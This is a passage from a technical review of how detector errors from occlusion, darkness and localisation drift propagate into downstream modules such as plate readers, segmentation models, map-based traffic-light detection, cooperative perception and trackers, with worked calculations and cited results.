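Onyenweaku and colleagues estimate a pedestrian's distance from box height and from a depth map, and treat disagreement between the two as a sign of occlusion. For one visible pedestrian in a KITTI image, box height gave 10.5 metres and the depth map gave 10.7. For an occluded pedestrian in the same image, box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6.

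Their score is the smallest depth in the box multiplied by the box height. With the camera in the example above, a visible person scores about 1,280 at any distance, since the box is 64 pixels tall at 20 metres and 128 pixels tall at 10 metres. If an occluder 14 metres away covers part of the person at 20 metres, the score falls to 896. Ranking pedestrians by occlusion doesn't require the focal length or real height, because these would scale every score by the same amount. The method needs an existing depth network but no training on examples of occlusion.

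The researchers measured the ranking by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen occluded pedestrian as more occluded than a randomly chosen visible one. Random ranking would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.909 for heavy occlusion, which here includes the "unknown" group, and 0.775 for partial occlusion. With annotated boxes for all 709 pedestrians, including those the detector missed, the AUC for heavy occlusion was 0.888.

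Two checks support the explanation. Occluded pedestrians were farther away on average, but the AUC for heavy occlusion was still 0.894 to 0.925 among pedestrians at similar distances. A short box also lowers the score, so box error could have produced part of the signal. But replacing the predicted heights with annotated ones lowered the AUC only to 0.899, so nearly all of the signal came from the depth map.

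The method fails if the depth network adds a fixed distance to every reading. With 2 metres added, a visible person scores about 1,540 at 10 metres and 1,340 at 40 metres, so distant people begin to look occluded. Users can check for this offset without occlusion labels by testing whether the scores of visible people change with distance. In recordings from a real robot with its camera 19 centimetres above the ground, a version of the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

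Onyenweaku and colleagues did not test the score at night, in rain or in dense crowds, where the nearest surface in a box may belong to another pedestrian. The score also requires a box, so it cannot flag the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians whom the detector missed.

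## Modules that work only inside the detected box

Many downstream modules need the pixels inside a detector's box, whereas a distance formula needs only the box's height. The software crops the image to the box, resizes the crop and passes it to a second model as its only input.

Number-plate readers often work only inside the detected box. *BLPR* (2026) lists the typical steps as finding the plate, correcting its geometry, recognising the characters and post-processing the text. Face recognition systems usually find a face before comparing it with stored ones. Pose estimators locate points on the body, such as elbows and knees, often in an image cropped to one person. Some segmentation models take a box and mark the pixels that belong to the object in it.

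Cropping can improve accuracy substantially by removing distractions and enlarging small details. In *Show Me the Answer*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds items users ask for on dashboards (screens showing several charts), such as the highest bar in the lower-right chart. The system answered 66.8% of test questions correctly when it cropped the chart first, and 26.2% when the second model had to search the whole screen.

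The second model fails if the detector returns no box, and it can fail if the box cuts off the target or includes a neighbouring object.

### How a crop goes wrong

If the detector misses an object, the second model never runs on it. A number-plate system then has no record of the car, not even one marked "unreadable". Testers usually compute the second model's accuracy only from the objects it received, so this accuracy, like box error, can appear to improve when the detector misses the hardest objects.

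*AiOS* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates the three-dimensional shape of people. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system found 90% of the people in the AGORA test set, with an average error of 91.9 millimetres. At a threshold of 0.3, it found 95%, and the average error rose to 98.9 millimetres. The error rose because the lower threshold let in harder cases, many of them people behind other people or objects, not because the system had become worse at estimating shape.

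AGORA therefore also reports an adjusted error, which is the average error divided by a combined score for precision and recall. One older system, BEDLAM, had an average error of 103.8 millimetres but found only 59% of the people, so its adjusted error was 142.2.

A box that cuts off the target is harder to notice, because it may still count as correct when the detector is evaluated. Suppose a car seen from behind is 200 pixels wide and 160 high, and its number plate lies between 120 and 136 pixels below the top of the roof. A hard shadow crosses the back of the car, and the detector's box ends at the shadow's edge, 112 pixels below the top of the roof. The box covers the car's full width and 70% of its height, so its IoU is 0.70 and it passes the usual threshold of 0.5. However, the crop contains the roof and the rear window but no part of the plate.

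A stricter overlap test would not fully solve this. If a box cuts off one of a plate's seven evenly spaced characters but otherwise fits exactly, the IoU is still 6/7, or about 0.86.

The second model needs a box that contains the part it works on, but IoU also penalises boxes that are too large. A box that contains the whole car but has three times the car's area has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as an error, though a plate reader could still succeed with that crop.

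Even a perfect box can include a neighbour. In the earlier example of two pedestrian boxes with an IoU of 0.6, the front person's box covers three quarters of the rear person's. A pose estimator that expects one person per crop may then attach the front person's arm to the rear person. Sun and colleagues say this problem is common in crowds. They add that cropping discards the person's location in the full image, which matters for 3D estimates because a camera views someone at the edge of the picture from a different angle than someone in the middle.

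### Counting the failures

The failure rate of a two-stage system has two parts:

P(system fails) = P(first wrong) × P(system fails, given first wrong) + P(first right) × P(system fails, given first right).

If the detector misses a person, the system always fails for that person. In AegisBench, YOLOv11 found 89.1% of the people in SARD's clear images and 18.4% after the images were darkened by 1.60 stops. Suppose a second model fails on 10% of the people it receives, regardless of lighting. Adding the detector's misses to the second model's failures, the system fails for 10.9% + 8.9% = 19.8% of people in the clear images and 81.6% + 1.8% = 83.4% in the darkened ones. A better second model could reduce the failure rate in the darkened images by at most 1.8 percentage points.

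The dashboard study is one of the few to publish the counts needed for the formula. The first stage uses RT-DETR to find candidate charts, ranks them against the question and has a larger model check the choice. The second stage receives the cropped chart and draws a box around the requested item. Zhang and colleagues counted each stage as correct if its box had an IoU above 0.5. They also ran the second stage on the annotators' crop of the correct chart to see whether it could have found the item had the first stage been perfect.

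| | First stage wrong | First stage right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 38 | 376 | 414 |
| System failed | 24 | 150 | 174 |
| System failed, but second stage was right on the true crop | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| System succeeded, but second stage was wrong on the true crop | 2 | 16 | 18 |

With these numbers, the formula gives

(38/414 × 24/38) + (376/414 × 150/376) = 0.058 + 0.362 = 0.420.

The system failed in 42% of cases, mostly after a correct first stage. In 135 of the 150, the second stage also failed on the true crop. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the second stage's difficulty with small or sparse targets. On the test questions, the system was right for 41 of 45 numeric cards but 7 of 27 line charts.

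The reported error propagation rate is 24/38, or 63.2%. This overstates the share of first-stage errors that caused a failure, because 9 of the 24 cases also failed with the true crop, so a perfect first stage would not have saved them. The rate is also uncertain, because 24 failures in 38 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 47% and 77%.

With true crops throughout, 162 cases would have failed instead of 174. The detected crops caused 30 second-stage failures but prevented 18 others, so first-stage errors added a net 12 failures, about 3% of all cases.

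Zhang and colleagues conclude that in the 15 failures where both stages were right on their own, the crop had cut off part of what the second stage needed, as in the number-plate example. That probably explains some of them. But in 16 other cases with an accepted chart box, the second stage succeeded on the detected crop and failed on the true one, which missing pixels cannot explain. The similar counts suggest that a slight change in the crop could make many of these answers right or wrong.

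The system still succeeded in 14 of the 38 cases where the first stage was wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the boxes in these 14 cases failed the overlap test but still contained the target. This is one reason why multiplying the two stages' separate accuracies can mislead. The first stage was right in 90.8% of cases, and the second was right in 60.9% when given true crops, which would predict 55.3% success rather than the actual 58.0%.

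When Zhang and colleagues replaced RT-DETR with YOLOv8x, the first stage's accuracy on the test questions fell from 92.1% to 84.0%. If the two conditional failure rates stayed at 63.2% and 39.9%, the formula gives a rough forecast that the overall failure rate would rise by only about 2 percentage points.

The rates do not apply to street scenes, because charts have sharp edges and are not occluded or shadowed. The dashboard system also normally crops some chart, even if it is the wrong one, whereas a street detector in the dark often returns no box, so the second model cannot succeed. The accounting and the gap between overlap and coverage still apply, because both follow from the two-stage design.

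### How accurate the box has to be

Researchers can measure how much a second model depends on its box by changing the true box by a controlled amount. In *Looking Locally*, Traub and Butz (2026) did this for 16 segmentation models. At a noise level of 10%, for example, they shifted the centre of the box by 10% of its diagonal and made its sides 10% longer or shorter. The table gives the average IoU, in percent, between the predicted and true object outlines over six image collections.

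| Model | True box | 2.5% noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-H | 75.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 67.9 | 47.4 |
| SAM2-L | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| FastSAM-x | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 43.6 |
| FLIP-Tiny | 76.1 | 71.2 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 30.8 |
| FLIP-Large | 79.5 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 26.3 |

SAM and SAM2 are versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model, and FLIP is Traub and Butz's own design. For a square box, 10% noise produces an IoU of roughly 0.66 to 0.70 with the true box, and 20% noise produces roughly 0.43 to 0.50. A detection that barely meets the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is therefore nearly as inaccurate as the boxes in the last column, where SAM2-L loses about two fifths of its accuracy.

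The models differ so much because they use the box in different ways. SAM processes the whole image first, then uses the box to identify which object to outline. FLIP uses the box to choose which parts of the image to process in detail, and it never marks a pixel outside the box as part of the object. This makes FLIP small and fast, but if the box misses the feet, the outline must miss them too. FastSAM, which also processes the full image, is the least sensitive to box errors but starts from a much lower score.

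A test with true boxes alone would favour FLIP-Large, but with 2.5% noise in the boxes it falls behind both SAM models and the smallest version of FLIP. Anyone choosing a second model therefore needs to test it with boxes like those it will receive. Random noise only approximates a detector's errors, which can follow a pattern, such as leaving out the legs of people behind parked cars.

Average curves can also hide occasional large failures. For *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 people to draw boxes around objects in 500 images. They gave the resulting 25,000 boxes, 50 per image, to 15 segmentation models. The boxes for an object were usually close together, but the quality of the models' outlines varied by about 15% on average from one person's box to another's.

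On most of the ten image collections, the rank correlation between box accuracy and outline quality averaged 0.4 or less, where 1 would mean that a better box always gave a better outline. A detector's box score is therefore a poor guide to how well a segmentation model will do with any particular box.

Moskalenko and colleagues tried about a million boxes for each of a few objects, all centred on the object but with different widths and heights. Some boxes that differed by one pixel gave very different outlines. In video, a detector's box often flickers by a pixel or more, so an outline could change abruptly even if the object had hardly moved.

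They then wrote a program to find the worst box a person might plausibly draw. It adjusts the box step by step to make the outline less accurate, with a penalty for boxes unlike those in the study. The worst plausible box lowered the outline's IoU by about 30 points on average compared with a tight box. On COCO images, the largest SAM model's score fell from 87.5 to 74.7, and the largest SAM 2.1 model's fell from 87.8 to 59.8. The best plausible box raised scores by only about 3 points.

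The 30-point loss is a worst case and does not predict the usual loss with a detector's boxes, because a detector does not search for the most damaging box and its errors differ from those people make when drawing boxes on a screen. At the 2.5% noise level, the largest SAM lost only 0.3 points on average. Together, the two studies suggest that small box errors are usually harmless to such models but occasionally ruin an outline, and that the size of the box error does not reliably predict when this happens.

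### Pose estimation with true and detected boxes

Pose estimation provides a direct comparison between detected and true boxes, although the comparison dates from 2020. *Whole-Body Human Pose Estimation in the Wild* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents ZoomNet, which uses boxes twice. Faster R-CNN first finds each person. ZoomNet then locates points on the body and feet, draws boxes around the face and hands, and enlarges those areas to place 68 points on the face and 21 on each hand.

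The researchers replaced ZoomNet's face and hand boxes with the annotated ones and ran the last step again. Average precision rose from 0.623 to 0.819 for faces, from 0.401 to 0.485 for hands, and from 0.541 to 0.777 for all 133 points together. The annotated boxes closed about half of the gap to a perfect score of 1 for faces, but only a seventh for hands. Most of the difficulty with hands must have other causes, such as their small size, their many poses or the objects they hold.

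These gains probably overstate the harm that the predicted boxes did. Annotators drew the true boxes by hand, and Jin and colleagues define such a box as the smallest rectangle around the points on the face or hand, so its edges should lie very close to the outermost points. Those points are part of what the model has to predict, and even an excellent detector's box would not locate them so precisely. However, the person boxes came from Faster R-CNN in both runs, so the comparison leaves out the harm from missed or badly boxed people.

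In a weaker test in 2024, Sun and colleagues took two existing crop-based systems, OSX and SMPLer-X, and replaced the boxes used in the original papers with boxes from their own system, a single network that finds people and estimates their shape without cropping. The average error fell from 122.8 to 121.3 millimetres for OSX and from 99.7 to 98.3 millimetres for SMPLer-X.

They interpret this as evidence that crop-based systems are sensitive to box quality. The improvement is only about 1.5 millimetres, but the new boxes also covered more people, including harder cases, so the benefit for people present in both sets was probably larger. The experiment compares two detectors and cannot show how either system would do with perfect boxes.

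With the same boxes and therefore the same people, SMPLer-X had an error of 98.3 millimetres and Sun and colleagues' system had an error of 98.9. This is some evidence that cropping did not put SMPLer-X at an obvious disadvantage, although SMPLer-X also benefited from a large model and extensive training data.

### From bad light to a wrong reading

The experiments so far change the box but not the lighting or how much of the object is visible. Number-plate research comes closer to testing the full chain, from poor lighting or occlusion to a bad box to errors in the next module, since some of its test images show night scenes or partly hidden plates.

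*An Embedded Real-Time License Plate Recognition System for Complex Traffic Scenes* (2026) describes a system that crops each detected plate and passes it to a character recogniser. On one dataset, the recogniser read 97.4% of characters correctly but only 87.9% of whole plates, because one wrong character makes the whole plate reading wrong. The recogniser typically misreads one character when a plate is partly hidden. The system replaces any character below a confidence threshold with a space, so the application receives a visible gap instead of a wrong character. This helps when a reading is uncertain, but if the detector misses the plate, there are no recognised characters to replace.

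License plate readers can still work well at night. *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) reports that its complete system, from finding the plate to reading it, was correct on 94.6% of 889 night images. Errors in finding the plate therefore caused at most about 48 failures. Across the paper's tests, the complete system was only slightly less accurate than character recognition alone.

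Plates may be an unusually favourable case, though, because many countries require them to be reflective. In headlights, a plate can be bright when a pedestrian beside it is almost invisible. There is also no daytime score for the same plates, so the night score doesn't show how many failures darkness caused.

Other studies test the second model without running the detector first. *MicroCharNet* (2026) presents a very small model that finds the characters on a plate, and tests it only on plates that were already cropped. The paper lists changes in lighting, blur and steep tilt as possible causes of failure, and says that performance on full scenes needs further study. Scores on these crops leave out every plate that a detector would have missed or cut off.

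Jin and colleagues' face tests also show that errors rise when the image is poor, even if the crop is right. On face crops taken from the annotations, the average error in placing facial points, adjusted for face size, was 2.51 for the sharpest images and 19.13 for the blurriest. Long exposures in dim light cause blur, so low light can make a second model less accurate even if the detector works perfectly. However, some of these faces may have counted as blurry only because they were small in the original photograph, so blur from exposure may not explain the whole difference.

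None of these studies isolates how darkness or occlusion worsens the box and how the worse box then causes errors in the second model. An experimenter could do this for darkness by photographing the same plates by day and by night and reading each photograph twice, once from the true box and once from the detector's. Suppose the system read 98% of plates from true boxes and 97% from detected boxes by day, but 90% and 75% by night. Darkness would then have lowered accuracy by 8 points by making the characters harder to read, and by another 14 by making the detector draw worse boxes or miss plates entirely.

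## How an error in a vehicle's own position causes missed detections

Traffic-light software often uses the vehicle's estimated position to crop the image before the detector runs. If that estimate is wrong, the crop may not contain the light, and the detector will then miss it even in perfect visibility.

### Using a map to find a traffic light

Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, mapped the three-dimensional positions of more than four thousand traffic lights so that a car's software could predict where each one would appear in the camera image. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses the same idea. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, written for version 2.0, describes these steps:

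1. The software looks up the car's estimated position in a detailed map and retrieves the corner points of any traffic light ahead.
2. It projects these points into the camera image, which gives a box where the light should appear.
3. It enlarges this box to a region of interest, because errors in the position, the map or the camera's calibration can shift the prediction.
4. A detector searches the region and returns a box for each light it finds.
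5. The software selects the box that best fits the expected light, and a second network classifies its colour.

If the detector finds no light in the region, the software reports the colour as "unknown".

Cropping saves computation because a region of 400 by 400 pixels has about 8% of the pixels in a 1,920-by-1,080 image, so the detector can process it quickly without shrinking it. Fairfield and Urmson's map also helps the software choose among several lights, because it records what each light controls. At a large junction, the image may show lights for other lanes and for the next junction, and a detector's boxes don't indicate which light applies to the car.

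*Robust Traffic Light and Arrow Detection Using Digital Map* assumes an estimate of the vehicle's position accurate to within decimetres. Matching laser scans to a detailed map can achieve this, but ordinary satellite positioning cannot.

Larger errors also arise in normal driving. As Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, buildings, trees and tunnels can block the satellite signal. The vehicle's estimated position then drifts from its true position and jumps back when the signal returns. They simulate drifts of up to 2 metres that build up over 4 to 10 seconds, a pattern they chose to match their experience of real errors.

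### How far the region moves

A point X metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. If the estimated position is wrong by d metres to the side, the software's value for X is also wrong by d. The predicted point therefore shifts by

f × d / Z pixels.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sideways error of 3 metres in the vehicle's position shifts the predicted point in the image for a light 26 metres away by about 231 pixels.

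An error along the road matters much less. A light 5 metres above the camera and 26 metres ahead appears 385 pixels above the centre of the image. If the vehicle's estimated position is 3 metres too far back, the software uses a distance of 29 metres and calculates that the light should appear 345 pixels above the centre, only about 40 pixels too low.

With this lens, each degree of error in the vehicle's heading shifts the prediction by about 35 pixels, whatever the distance to the light. The sideways error in metres grows with distance, so one degree corresponds to 0.45 metres for a light 26 metres away and 1.75 metres for one 100 metres away.

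Developers must decide how much error the region should allow for. The default settings in the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_map_based_detector* allow for errors of 0.25 metres to either side and half a degree in heading. If these margins are added together, the region extends about 37 pixels beyond each side of a light 26 metres away, with the lens assumed above. A sideways position error of more than about half a metre would then cut off part of the light. Autoware intends these margins for calibration errors and vibration, so little may remain for position error. Users can set wider margins, but a larger region takes longer to search and is more likely to contain a light for another lane.

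### The wrong light in Apollo

Tang, Shen and Chen (2021) tested how position errors affect a complete driving system in *Fooling Perception via Location*. They ran Apollo 5.0, the latest version their driving simulator fully supported, on a two-lane road with several junctions. The traffic light at the first junction was red and the one at the next was green. When the estimated position was correct, the car always stopped at the red light. They then shifted the estimated position sideways by 1 to 5 metres and ran the simulation five times for each setting.

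With errors of up to 2 metres, the region still contained the red light and the car stopped. With errors of 3 to 4.5 metres, the region contained the next junction's green light but not the red one. The car drove through the red light in at least 80% of runs at each of these settings, including all five at 3 metres. With errors above 4.5 metres, the region contained neither light, and the car stopped.

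In a second scenario, the first traffic light was green and the next was red. A 5-metre error left no traffic light in the region, and the car stopped at the green light in every run.

The projection formula shows how a medium-sized error can be more dangerous than a large one. Suppose both lights are 4 metres to the right of the camera and 5 metres above it, with the red one 26 metres ahead and the green one 50 metres ahead. With the same lens, the red light appears 308 pixels to the right of the image's centre and the green light 160 pixels. The region extends 200 pixels in every direction from the red light's predicted position. Suppose also that the car's estimated position is too far to the right.

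| Sideways error | Region, in pixels right of centre | Red light (308) | Green light (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 108 to 508 | inside | inside |
| 2 m | −46 to 354 | inside | inside |
| 3 m | −123 to 277 | outside | inside |
| 5 m | −277 to 123 | outside | outside |

In the first two rows, the software can still choose correctly, because the red light is closer to the predicted point. In the third row, the region contains only the green light. The direction of the error also matters, because the region would contain neither light if the estimated position were 3 metres too far to the left. These distances are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the simulation.

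In these runs, the detector found the green light and gave it the correct box and colour. A test that scored only the detector's boxes within the region would therefore have shown no errors.

The success rates are rough, because five failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 50%. Tang and colleagues tested one driving system on one simulated road, and they note that the results depend on the car's speed and the road's shape. Their car relied on satellite positioning alone, while most highly automated cars combine it with laser scans, which makes large position errors less likely. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which deliberate interference shifted such a combined estimate by as much as 10 metres.

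### Plausible but wrong map data

Networks that use a map in other ways can also do worse with plausible but wrong information than with obviously wrong information. *NavMapFusion* (2025) presents a network that draws lane markings and road edges around a car, using an ordinary navigation map as an additional input. The network scored 26.6% mAP with the correct part of the map, 20.1% with a part from a random location, possibly nowhere near a road, and 17.8% with the part for a different place where the test car had driven. A comparable network that used no navigation map scored 22.4%, which is better than the score with either wrong map.

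Training with position errors removed most of this loss. When a tenth of the training examples were paired with a map of another location, the network scored 24.0% even when every test used a wrong map. With the correct map, it scored 24.7%, down from 26.6% without this training. A map of the wrong place contains no useful information about the road ahead, so the network must have learned to rely mainly on its sensors.

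Position errors can also harm a detector during training. Developers can label training images automatically by projecting a map into them, but a wrong position then puts the labels in the wrong place. Blumberg and colleagues trained a network to detect lane markings, road edges and crossings on such labels. Its mAP fell from 45.8 with accurate labels to 27.0 when the position was off by up to 2 metres in a smooth, wavelike pattern. When the error instead built up to at most 2 metres and then jumped back, mAP fell only to about 40.

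### Changes since the Apollo study

Driving systems still use map-based regions to find traffic lights. Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, call projecting mapped lights into the image "a common strategy" for finding the relevant one. Autoware calculates a region from the map and can restrict the search to lights on the planned route. A YOLOX detector then searches the region and returns an empty box if it finds no light, according to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_fine_detector*.

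Newer software relies more on matching the map to lights that the detector has already found. The Autoware Foundation's *The autoware_traffic_light_selector* describes a component that picks the relevant light by comparing the boxes of detected lights with the predicted positions. It scores each match by generalised IoU, which falls below zero as two separate boxes move apart. The default limit is −0.5, which two equal-sized boxes side by side reach when their centres are three box widths apart. This allows a much larger shift than an ordinary overlap test would.

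A research car at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also combines YOLO detections with a map. Its software accepts differences between a detected traffic light and the mapped one only within a set tolerance, according to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025).

### Searching the whole image first

If the detector searches the whole image, a position error can't make it search the wrong area. The software still needs the car's position afterwards to determine which of the detected lights applies to the car.

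*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, built for a self-driving car in Vitória, Brazil. YOLOv3 draws a box around each traffic light it detects in the image. The software projects the mapped lights into the image, each surrounded by a sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres, and discards every box whose centre lies outside all the spheres. It takes the colour from the remaining box closest to a mapped light. If no box remains, it reports the light as "off", and the car slows down to stop.

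A sideways position error of more than about 1.5 metres would therefore make this system discard the correct box. Apollo 5.0 tolerated a larger error in simulation, so whole-image detection isn't automatically more robust. The car's positioning system, which uses laser scans, was accurate to within 0.14 metres sideways and 0.28 metres along the road, well inside the limit. One advantage of whole-image detection is that when the position is wrong, the software still has the discarded boxes and could use them to recognise that the map and the image disagree.

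The map also makes it possible to use a lower confidence threshold, because it removes most of the extra false alarms that a lower threshold produces. On four shorter stretches of road, the system first read the light correctly at 84 to 100 metres with a threshold of 0.2, and at 59 to 100 metres with a threshold of 0.5.

Searching the whole image takes time and loses detail. YOLOv3 needed about 47 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card, even though the system had shrunk the images to 608 by 608 pixels. Shrinking makes distant lights harder to detect. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a light 0.3 metres wide and 100 metres away is 6 pixels wide in the original image and only 3 after the image is shrunk to half its width. Possatti and colleagues found that their detector handled small lights poorly. They proposed map-based regions as a future improvement because a crop could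 keep the full resolution.

Faster detectors have made it more practical to search whole images. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, replaced an earlier map-first system with one that runs YOLOv5 on whole images from two cameras. They argue that searching only map-based regions can fail when the position error is large or when new lights are missing from the map. Their software matches detected lights to mapped ones by minimizing the total difference between the paired boxes, and it rejects pairs that are too far apart or of different types. If a detected light has no match on the map, the software estimates its distance from the size of its box and tracks it anyway. This would let the car respond to temporary lights at roadworks.

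On a server with a powerful graphics card, the YOLOv5 detector alone processed 109 images per second. Adding map matching reduced this to 57, and also tracking the lights over time reduced it to 54, which is still fast enough for live video. Using the map lowered the average error in the lights' estimated positions from 1.19 to 0.39 metres. These tests don't vary the error in the car's own position, so they don't show how much more robust the new design is to it.

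In an online discussion among Autoware developers, *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*, one participant proposed giving the detector the whole image so that it could find lights missing from the map and depend less on an accurate region. The software could still use the cropped region in most basic situations.

### Doing without the map

Software can also choose the relevant traffic light from the image alone, without using the vehicle's position. Simple rules, such as choosing the largest and highest light, often fail at complex junctions, according to Schmidt and colleagues. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) instead detect the arrows painted on the road and match them to the arrows on the traffic lights. Painted arrows are larger and easier to see than the signals, but another car can hide them.

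Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, trained a network to predict from a single image whether the signals allow a car to go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. They used map information to label the training images, but the trained network runs without it. The network predicted "go" for 13.7% of the movements that had to stop, and "stop" for 4.2% of those that could go. Its predictions for all four movements were correct in 80.3% of the images. On the same images, the method from *TLD-READY* predicted "go" for 30.2% of the movements that had to stop.

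An error rate of 13.7% is high for a decision about red lights, although a car sees each light in many images and could combine them. Zou and colleagues did not test a system with an accurate map and position on the same images, so the results don't show how much of the error comes from leaving the map out.

### When vehicles share what they detect

A car can learn about objects hidden from its own sensors if other vehicles or roadside units share their data. The sender transmits boxes or feature maps along with its position and heading, and the receiving car uses both vehicles' positions to convert the data to its own point of view. An error in either position shifts all the data the car receives from that sender. If each vehicle's position is typically off by 0.2 metres and the two errors are independent, their relative position is typically off by 0.28 metres.

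Small shifts matter because the usual test for shared detection requires an IoU of 0.7. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a sideways shift of 0.32 metres lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect box to that limit. A heading error of 0.2 degrees shifts an object 50 metres away by another 0.17 metres.

*mmCooper* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) measured how random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4 metres affect vehicle detection with laser scanners. The tests used OPV2V, a simulated dataset with several connected cars, and DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings from cars and roadside sensors. The table gives average precision, in percent, at an IoU of 0.7.

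| Method | OPV2V, 0 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | DAIR-V2X, 0 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| When2com | 70.8 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 39.5 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| V2X-ViT | 77.8 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| mmCooper | 86.4 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 56.1 | 51.5 | 47.7 |

On the real recordings, the older method V2X-ViT was slightly better than no sharing at a position error of 0.2 metres and worse at 0.4 metres. When2com was worse than no sharing even without added errors, although Liu and colleagues write that this happens only above 0.2 metres. In the simulated data, every method still benefited from sharing at 0.4 metres. Sharing helped more in the simulated data to begin with, so the methods could lose more accuracy before the benefit disappeared.

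Results from a simpler method that shares only finished boxes show that the errors mainly shift objects rather than hide them. On DAIR-V2X, with position errors of 0.2 metres, heading errors of 0.2 degrees and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the method scored 51.1 at an IoU limit of 0.5, slightly above the 50.0 without sharing, so the shared boxes helped to find vehicles. At the stricter limit of 0.7, it scored 34.5, well below the 43.6 without sharing, because the shared boxes were often too far off.

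Liu and colleagues reduce the harm in two ways. When their software combines feature maps, it also searches the cells around each expected location, and it corrects or discards boxes from other vehicles that don't fit the combined data. In tests with small position and heading errors and a short delay, removing the wider search lowered the score by 5.5 points on OPV2V and 1.0 on DAIR-V2X. Removing the box correction lowered it by 1.3 and 4.0 points, respectively.

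*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, October 2026) reported smaller drops in accuracy on DAIR-V2X. The method takes the last data received, adjusts it for the known movement of the vehicles and allows only limited further corrections, mostly where objects are likely. With an average delay of 300 milliseconds, average precision at an IoU of 0.7 was 0.640 without position errors. It fell to 0.634 with errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees, 0.602 with 0.3 metres and 0.3 degrees, and 0.589 with 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees.

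The largest position and heading errors lowered the score by 0.051, about twice as much as the delay, which had lowered it from 0.664 to 0.640. One reason is that the method was designed to compensate for delay. Another is that delay misplaces only moving vehicles, whereas an error in position or heading also shifts parked cars.

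## Trackers and counters: how missed frames become lost objects

Video usually shows each object in many frames, so missing it in one need not matter. A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into tracks, each with an identity number that should stay with one object. Planners use tracks to estimate where a pedestrian is heading, and counters use them to count people passing a gate. Both can fail if the detector misses the same object for many frames in a row.

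### Tracking by detection

Most trackers take a detector's boxes as their input, an approach called tracking by detection. For each new frame, a typical tracker works as follows:

1. It predicts where the box of each tracked object should now be, usually by assuming that the object keeps moving as it did before.
2. It pairs the predicted boxes with the new detections so that they overlap as much as possible, and rejects pairs whose IoU is too low.
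3. It updates each matched track with the new box.
4. It keeps an unmatched track for a limited number of frames, then drops it.
5. It starts a new track, with a new number, from a detection that fits no existing track.

A missed detection leaves the track with nothing to match, so the tracker has to rely on its prediction. Suppose a pedestrian 20 metres away is crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second. With a focal length of 700 pixels, the person's box is 64 pixels high and about 26 wide, and it moves 49 pixels per second. If the person stops just as the detector begins to miss them, the predicted box keeps moving. After a third of a second it is 16 pixels off, and its IoU with the true box is 0.23. If the detector then finds the person again, a tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 would treat them as someone new.

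A shifted or shortened box can also fail the overlap test, for example when someone walks behind a parked car and the detector boxes only the visible part. In a crowd, a shifted box may overlap a neighbour's predicted box more than the person's own, and the tracker may then swap the two people's numbers. Even if the match succeeds, the tracker counts part of the shift as movement, which makes its next prediction worse.

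*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents software that checks for both problems while a detector and tracker are running. One rule requires an object that scores above 0.8 to have scored above 0.7 in the previous frame, unless it is near the edge of the image. Another requires an object's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%. The simulated test scenes include a cyclist on a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian, but the paper reports only how fast the checks run, not how often the detections failed them.

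A tracker that pairs only boxes with the same label cannot match an object whose label changes. If the label of someone pushing a bicycle switches from "person" to "bicycle", the tracker loses one object and starts another. Other systems keep following the object when its label changes but discard its past positions, as Uber's did before the fatal crash in Tempe.

Some trackers use low-scoring boxes. ByteTrack, for example, matches high-scoring boxes first, then tries to continue the remaining tracks with low-scoring ones. This can help when a person walks from light into shadow, but it helps less if the person was in shadow from the start, because ByteTrack starts new tracks only from high-scoring boxes.

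### Runs of missed frames

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider an automated car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five further misses lead to a crash. Both numbers are assumptions from an earlier safety-case template, not measurements. Elsewhere, the study uses a speed of 40 km/h and a rate of 10 frames per second. At those values, nine frames last 0.9 seconds, and the moving car travels 10 metres in that time.

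If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses nine given frames in a row is p⁹.

| Misses per frame | Nine in a row | Fourteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00002 | 0.00000005 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

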